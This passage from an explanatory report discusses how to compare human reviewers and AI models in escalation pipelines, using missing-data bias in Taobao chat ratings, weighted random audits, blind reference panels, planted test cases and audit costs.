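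### The missing ratings

Customers rated only 17% of chats, which weakens even the randomised results on ratings. Coppock (2018) explains in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* that analysing only the people who respond "de-randomizes" an experiment if the treatment can affect who responds. He re-examined an experiment that sent election officials emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. Among officials who replied, replies to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, which was not statistically significant. When he counted a missing reply as unfriendly, the difference was 6.1 points and significant. For officials who would have replied to either name, the data were consistent with any effect from −66 to +65 points.

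A customer who doesn't leave a rating still has an opinion, so the problem on Taobao is missing data. Wang and colleagues point out that treated and control workers had similar response rates, but different kinds of customer may have responded. Suppose half of all customers are satisfied and would give a 5, and the other half would give a 1, with or without the agent:

| Per 100 customers | Satisfied customers who leave a rating | Dissatisfied customers who leave a rating | Average rating |
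|---|---|---|---|
| Person from the start | 10 | 7 | 3.35 |
| Agent first | 8 | 9 | 2.88 |

Both rows have the same satisfaction and a 17% response rate, but the average rating falls by 0.47 points, which is more than it fell in the experiment. There is no direct evidence that the agent changed who left ratings in this way, but similar response rates can't rule it out.

The matched data also suggest that frustrated customers are more likely to leave a rating. Customers rated 23% of the chats in the emotional comparison, compared with 15% to 17% in the other comparisons. If they rated the matched control chats at the normal rate of about 16%, they rated about 31% of the emotional escalations. The most dissatisfied customers may therefore be overrepresented, which would make the average rating too low.

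Alibaba could apply one of Coppock's solutions here by counting one-star ratings per 100 chats, including unrated chats. Random assignment supports comparing this count because it is defined for every chat, although it would still mix dissatisfaction with willingness to complain. Repeat contacts and duration already cover every chat and don't have this problem.

### Did workers try less hard?

Wang and colleagues argue that emotional escalations went badly partly because workers put less effort into them. They counted the messages workers sent after the handover and had a language model score those messages. Its scores matched human annotators' in 92% to 95% of the chats they checked.

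| After the handover | Emotional escalation | Technical escalation | Human-initiated takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Information seeking (1 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Quality of solutions (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 44% | 58% | 57% |

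The researchers interpret this as learned helplessness, in which workers stop trying because they expect to fail. This is plausible, but the comparison was neither randomised nor matched, and nobody measured what the workers expected.

The worker's share of rounds (back-and-forth exchanges) is particularly weak evidence of low effort. The averages imply that the agent had about seven rounds with the customer before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one, so the worker's share would be much smaller after an emotional escalation even if the worker did just as much. Workers may also have asked fewer questions because the customer had already answered them, and offered worse solutions because no good one existed. The drop in proactive help is harder to explain this way, although some customers may have given up before the worker could do much.

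Workers also replied about a second more slowly in emotional escalations than in technical ones, but this difference could easily be chance. A slow reply isn't always a sign of low effort or bad for the customer. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment, also by Zhang and Narayandas, with 138 agents. When a bot had failed and a person with AI assistance then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. The same reply can therefore work worse after a bot has failed than in a new conversation.

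A better test of effort would compare these workers with control workers whose customers were equally frustrated but had not dealt with an AI. If the control workers also became less proactive, the cause would be frustrated customers in general rather than the handover.

### Would an earlier handover help?

Emotional escalations tended to happen late in the chat, after frustration had built up. Workers who took over on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results. Wang and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to timing.

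The ratings alone are weak evidence that acting early helps. Human-initiated takeovers lost 0.40 points less than emotional escalations, but the published standard errors suggest that a difference this large could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). These takeovers also involved both technical and emotional problems. If 56% were like the emotional escalations and 44% like the technical ones, the average loss would be the observed 0.52 points without any benefit from acting early.

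That mixture can't explain the other results. It would produce about 3.5 points more repeat contacts than fully human chats, but human-initiated takeovers had about three points fewer. It would also make the chats about 37% longer, but they were 10% longer. Acting early may therefore have helped, but workers may also have taken over chats with problems they knew they could solve quickly.

QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* reports a separate study by Paula Dootson and Yu-Shan Huang on when to tell customers that a person is available. Telling them late in a failed chatbot conversation made aggression more likely than telling them early. The effect reversed for customers who felt highly involved in the service, possibly because an early offer suggested that the company had staff available but had chosen not to use them.

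Some customers may dislike the possibility of a handover, no matter when it happens. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?* reports online experiments in which people used a chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time, partly because they were reluctant to start with an imperfect first stage that might transfer them to an expert.

Alibaba could test the effect of handover timing directly by making the frustration alert more sensitive for a random half of the workers who supervise the agent. It would need to compare all eligible chats in the two groups, not just the escalated ones. A more sensitive alert would also escalate mildly annoyed customers, which would probably raise the average rating of escalated chats even if earlier handovers helped nobody.

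## Auditing both channels with a random sample

An operator can avoid much of this guesswork by collecting the missing verdicts on a random sample of cases. The operator can sample some kinds of case far more heavily than others, as long as they know each case's chance of selection.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) reports a small audit of this kind. When a home-care agency needs to fill a shift, a model decides whether to contact each caregiver. The live system used GPT-5.4-nano. Wang trained a cheaper model, based on Qwen3-8B, on the recorded decisions, then compared the two models on 880 other decisions. Both approved the caregiver in 568, both rejected the caregiver in 235, and they disagreed in 77.

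A professional scheduler judged 192 of these cases blind, including every disagreement but only some of the agreements. The counts below for the agreed cases follow from Wang's published accuracies.

| | All cases | Judged | Weight | Tuned model right | Live model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed | 77 | 77 | 1 | 48 | 29 |
| Both rejected | 235 | 49 | 4.8 | 47 | 47 |
| Both approved | 568 | 66 | 8.6 | 59 | 59 |
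| Raw sample | | 192 | | 154 (80.2%) | 135 (70.3%) |
| Reweighted | 880 | | | 781 (88.8%) | 762 (86.6%) |

Each weight is the number of cases that one judged case represents, such as 235 / 49 = 4.8. (This is inverse probability weighting, with probabilities that the auditor chose.) For the tuned model, the reweighted total is

48 + 47 × 235/49 + 59 × 568/66 ≈ 781.

In the raw sample, the tuned model would have appeared ten points more accurate, when its lead was only 2.2 points. Both models would also have looked much less accurate than they were, because disagreements made up 40% of the sample but only 9% of all cases.

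Each reweighted accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The lead is more precise because it depends only on the disagreements, and the scheduler judged all of those. As an estimate for future decisions, the lead has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 4.1 points. The true interval may be wider because cases from the same agency are probably alike.

The tuned model was more accurate than the live model, but it also approved more of the caregivers the scheduler rejected (27%, compared with 20%).

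This audit compares two models by treating a human scheduler's decisions as correct, so the results can't show whether a scheduler would do the job better than either model. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than models do, even when all the caregivers are suitable, so some of the "wrong" approvals may have been harmless. The audit also covered only the 880 of 1,604 decisions whose prompts were short enough for the test setup, and no weighting can make them represent the other 724.

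### A procedure for an escalation pipeline

To compare people with a model, an operator needs verdicts from both on the same cases and a separate reference standard:

1. Log the model's answer to every case before routing it, along with the confidence score, the threshold and the model's configuration.
2. Use random numbers to send a fixed share of the retained cases to reviewers.
3. Put these cases in the same queue as the escalated ones, with nothing to show how each case got there.
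4. Record every case's probability of selection.
5. Have other people establish the right answers without seeing either verdict.
6. Weight the results to estimate each judge's accuracy over all cases, and calculate intervals.

Logging a model's answers when it gives them matters because it may answer differently later. When Wang reran the live home-care model on 150 of its recorded prompts, the model repeated its original decision only 72.7% of the time.

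The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a live system that looks for fraud in requests for advance benefit payments. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive a mixture of requests that a model rated high-risk and requests from a random control group. They don't see a risk rating and aren't told when the model referred a request.

Suppose an operator follows the procedure for 10,000 cases, with the same accuracies as in the first worked example. The router escalates 2,000 cases and retains 8,000. Reviewers also judge a random 5% of the retained cases.

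| | Retained cases audited | Escalated cases | Estimate for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases judged | 400 of 8,000 | 2,000 of 2,000 | |
| Weight | 20 | 1 | |
| Reviewers right | 388 | 1,500 | 9,260 (92.6%) |
| Model right | 380 | 1,200 | 8,800 (88.0%) |

An ordinary log would have shown 95% accuracy for the model and 75% for the reviewers. The audit shows that the reviewers are 4.6 points more accurate overall. If the reviewers alone were right on 16 of the 400 audited cases and the model alone was right on eight, the 95% interval for the reviewers' lead runs from 2.7 to 6.5 points.

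The audit also helps the operator decide what to escalate. The reviewers lead by 15 points on the escalated cases, so the operator should keep escalating those. On the retained cases they lead by two points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points, so it isn't clear that escalating more cases would help.

### When the model's configuration changes

The log needs to include the model's configuration because a small change to it can send different cases to reviewers. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in details such as the examples in the prompt. Accuracy, measured against human coders' topics, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different topics from different configurations.

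Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that flagged for human review any answer with a score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The table compares the default configuration with one that prompted the model to reason before answering.

| | Default | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Share flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy on unflagged questions | 83.6% | 68.7% |

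In a log, the default configuration would look 15 points more accurate than the other, although the real difference was about one point. The default's reviewers would receive 432 questions, on which the model was right about 45% of the time, while the other configuration's reviewers would receive about 11.

Part of this contrast comes from how the software read the scores. When the model reasoned first, the software may have taken the score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. An operator could easily make the same mistake. The study included no actual reviews, so it shows only how the workload would change.

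A random audit is valid under any of these configurations because selection doesn't depend on the score being meaningful. But an operator that changes the configuration should analyse cases from before and after the change separately, because the mix of escalated cases may differ.

### How many cases to audit

Having both judges assess the same cases gives a more precise comparison than giving each judge a separate sample. Let b be the share of cases on which only the human is right, c the share on which only the model is right, and n the number of cases. The 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about

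1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n).

If the human and the model judge the same 1,000 cases, and only the human is right on 8% of them (b) and only the model on 4% (c), the human leads by four percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. If they instead judged separate random samples of 1,000 cases each and scored 90% and 86%, the margin of error would be 2.8 points. Each sample would need almost 1,800 cases to match the paired design's margin of error.

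Having the human and the model judge the same cases helps because they tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose one is 90% accurate, the other is 86% accurate, and both are wrong on 6% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1.4% of cases, and pairing would give no advantage. With or without pairing, halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

Grouping cases before sampling can also improve precision, but only if the auditor divides the sample among the groups appropriately. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence and sampled 200 at random within the groups. When they sampled in proportion to group size, the estimate of overall accuracy was typically off by 2.5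 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When they took equal numbers from each group, it was off by 4.6 points, which is worse than not grouping at all.

The method doesn't require accurate confidence scores, because the scores only sort the answers into groups. The most precise allocation samples more answers from large groups and from groups in which accuracy is close to 50%. It was only 2.4 points better here, and it requires accuracies that the auditor doesn't yet know. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a small pilot.

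### Rare serious errors

A uniform random sample is a poor way to study errors that are rare but serious. Suppose 100 of 100,000 retained cases contain such an error. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would contain none. If it contained none, the auditor could only rule out a rate above about 0.3%, or 300 errors in the 100,000 cases. Finding one or two wouldn't show whether people or the model are better at catching them.

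Suppose a warning sign, such as a command that deletes files, picks out 2,000 cases containing 80 of the 100 serious errors. The auditor could sample 500 of these cases and 500 of the other 98,000, weighting each case by 4 in the first group and 196 in the second. The sample would contain about 20 serious errors, enough to start comparing the judges.

This design still estimates errors without the warning sign poorly. The sample would have a 90% chance of missing all 20 of them, and finding none among 500 cases would still be consistent with nearly 600 errors in that group. If the sample included one, the estimated total would rise by 196. An auditor should therefore report each group separately as well as the total.

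*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, used a sample of this kind to check a model's labels. In a pilot of 2,000 passages, the auditors checked 120 of the 223 that the model had labelled positive, but only 59 of the 1,740 with no positive vote from the model. Each missed positive found among those 59 would represent about 29 passages in the full group. The researchers also used the audited passages to refine their prompt and model settings. This is reasonable, but an operator would need fresh passages to measure the improved model fairly.

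### Establishing the right answers

Random selection doesn't help if the reference standard is biased towards one of the judges. The simplest mistake is to treat the reviewer's verdict as correct, which gives the reviewer 100% accuracy. DWP reports that its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection, but DWP counts a referral as correct when a member of staff declines the payment. The result is useful evidence about which cases the model refers, provided staff decisions are sound, but it doesn't measure how often staff are right.

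Reviewers who see a model's answer can bias the reference standard towards the model. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the majority vote set the final labels. The researchers scored GPT-4 against these labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

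Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to prevent this. The task was subjective and the workers were not specialists, so experts checking clear facts might be harder to influence.

An adjudicator who sees the reviewer's answer may favour the reviewer in the same way. Suppose the human is right on 90% of cases and the model on 86%, and adjudicators accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Choi and colleagues give the accuracy that such adjudicators would record as

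s × θ + α × (1 − θ),

where θ is the true accuracy, s is the share of right answers they accept and α is the share of wrong answers they accept. The recorded accuracies are then 87.5% and 84.5%. The human's lead shrinks from four points to three, but the ranking is correct. If the adjudicators see the model's reasoning and accept 40% of its wrong answers, its recorded accuracy rises to 87.3% and the human's lead almost disappears.

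If the auditor knows s and α, they can recover the true accuracy by subtracting α from the recorded accuracy and dividing the result by s − α. Estimating s and α requires a set of cases with more reliable answers, and a larger audit can't correct the error from poor estimates.

A blind panel is often the most practical reference standard. In *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen items without seeing the model's judgements or one another's answers, then discussed their disagreements. In an escalation audit, the panel should also exclude the reviewer whose verdict it is checking.

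Even a blind panel may share mistakes with one of the judges. If the reviewers and the panel learned the same wrong rule, the panel will mark the reviewers right and the model wrong. A panel of models is biased in the model's favor instead. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, Meta's Llama scored 0.44 against labels from unaided people but 0.62 against labels from GPT-4. In the public-services study, all eight configurations agreed on a topic for 191 questions that the human coders had classified differently. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

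Dropping disputed cases changes the case mix again. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although its answers did not change. It is better to count disputed cases in the total and show how the results would change if the panel had decided them the other way.

Checking decisions against later outcomes can avoid the problem of judging one opinion by another. For example, repayment records show whether approved borrowers were reliable. But outcomes can be slow to arrive, and they are missing for declined loans, just as they are for detained defendants.

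### Planted cases

Operators can also plant cases with known answers, as Anthropic did when it showed testers dangerous commands. This is particularly useful for rare errors, because the operator decides how many cases to include.

Airports have long tested security staff with software that adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require these tests, which help identify staff who miss too many threats. But some of the images look unrealistic, and results on fakes that are easy to recognise may reveal little about how staff would handle a real threat.

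The difficulty of planted cases also depends on who designs them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI reviewers could find 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so easy that the models quickly reached the maximum score. To make the errors harder to find, the researchers had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. For example, they removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure.

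Planted errors show how many errors a judge misses, but measuring how often it raises false alarms requires putting sound cases through the same process. No weighting can turn results on planted cases into an accuracy figure for ordinary work, because the cases were not sampled from it. Planted errors are best used alongside a random audit.

### Cost, workload and weaker reviewers

Audits use up some of the human time that escalation is meant to save. In the example of 10,000 cases, the audit adds 400 reviews to the existing 2,000, an increase of 20%. Larger systems can audit a smaller share of their cases, because precision depends mainly on sample size. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an audit of 1,000 out of 19,405 publications, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3.0 percentage points for a simple percentage. A sample of the same size from a million publications would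 give a margin of at most about 3.1 points.

Establishing the right answers may take more work than the extra reviews, especially with a panel of three. The home-care audit suggests that the panel can reduce this work by judging all the disagreements between the human and the model but only a small random sample of the agreements. This still gives an estimate of both the human's accuracy and the model's.

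An operator can also concentrate on the cases that would make the estimate most precise. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that selects some cases purely at random and others from groups where the results are hardest to predict. It records the selection probabilities and stops when the interval is narrow enough.

In tests by Choi and colleagues, using another model as the judge rarely reduced the number of human labels needed. On text questions, the judge could reduce it in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, even under ideal conditions. On questions with images, none of the 56 pairings did so. The judges accepted too many wrong answers, and correcting for their errors required many human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

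Audits can also overload reviewers, and adding many easy cases may change how they work. Managers may let reviewers skip audit cases during busy periods, but the sample would then underrepresent those periods. It is better to lower the selection rate and record the new probability. Human review can also make people wait longer for a decision. At DWP, legitimate requests that the model referred took a median of one day longer to pay.

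Most organisations have no routine audit of this kind, and even DWP's control group hasn't produced a precise fraud rate. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's most senior official, Schofield (2025) says DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent.

A more serious objection is that an audit may send cases to the weaker judge. If people were right on 90% of the retained cases and the model on 95%, letting the reviewers decide the 400 audited cases would cause about 20 extra errors. The operator can avoid this by recording the reviewer's verdict but still using the model's answer. Reviewers shouldn't know which of their verdicts will take effect, because they might be less careful with the others. If a reviewer reports a serious danger, a second person should look at the case before anyone acts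 on the model's answer.

This solution works only if the operator can record a verdict without acting on it. That isn't possible in a customer chat, so the operator would have to assign whole chats at random, and some customers would get the worse service.
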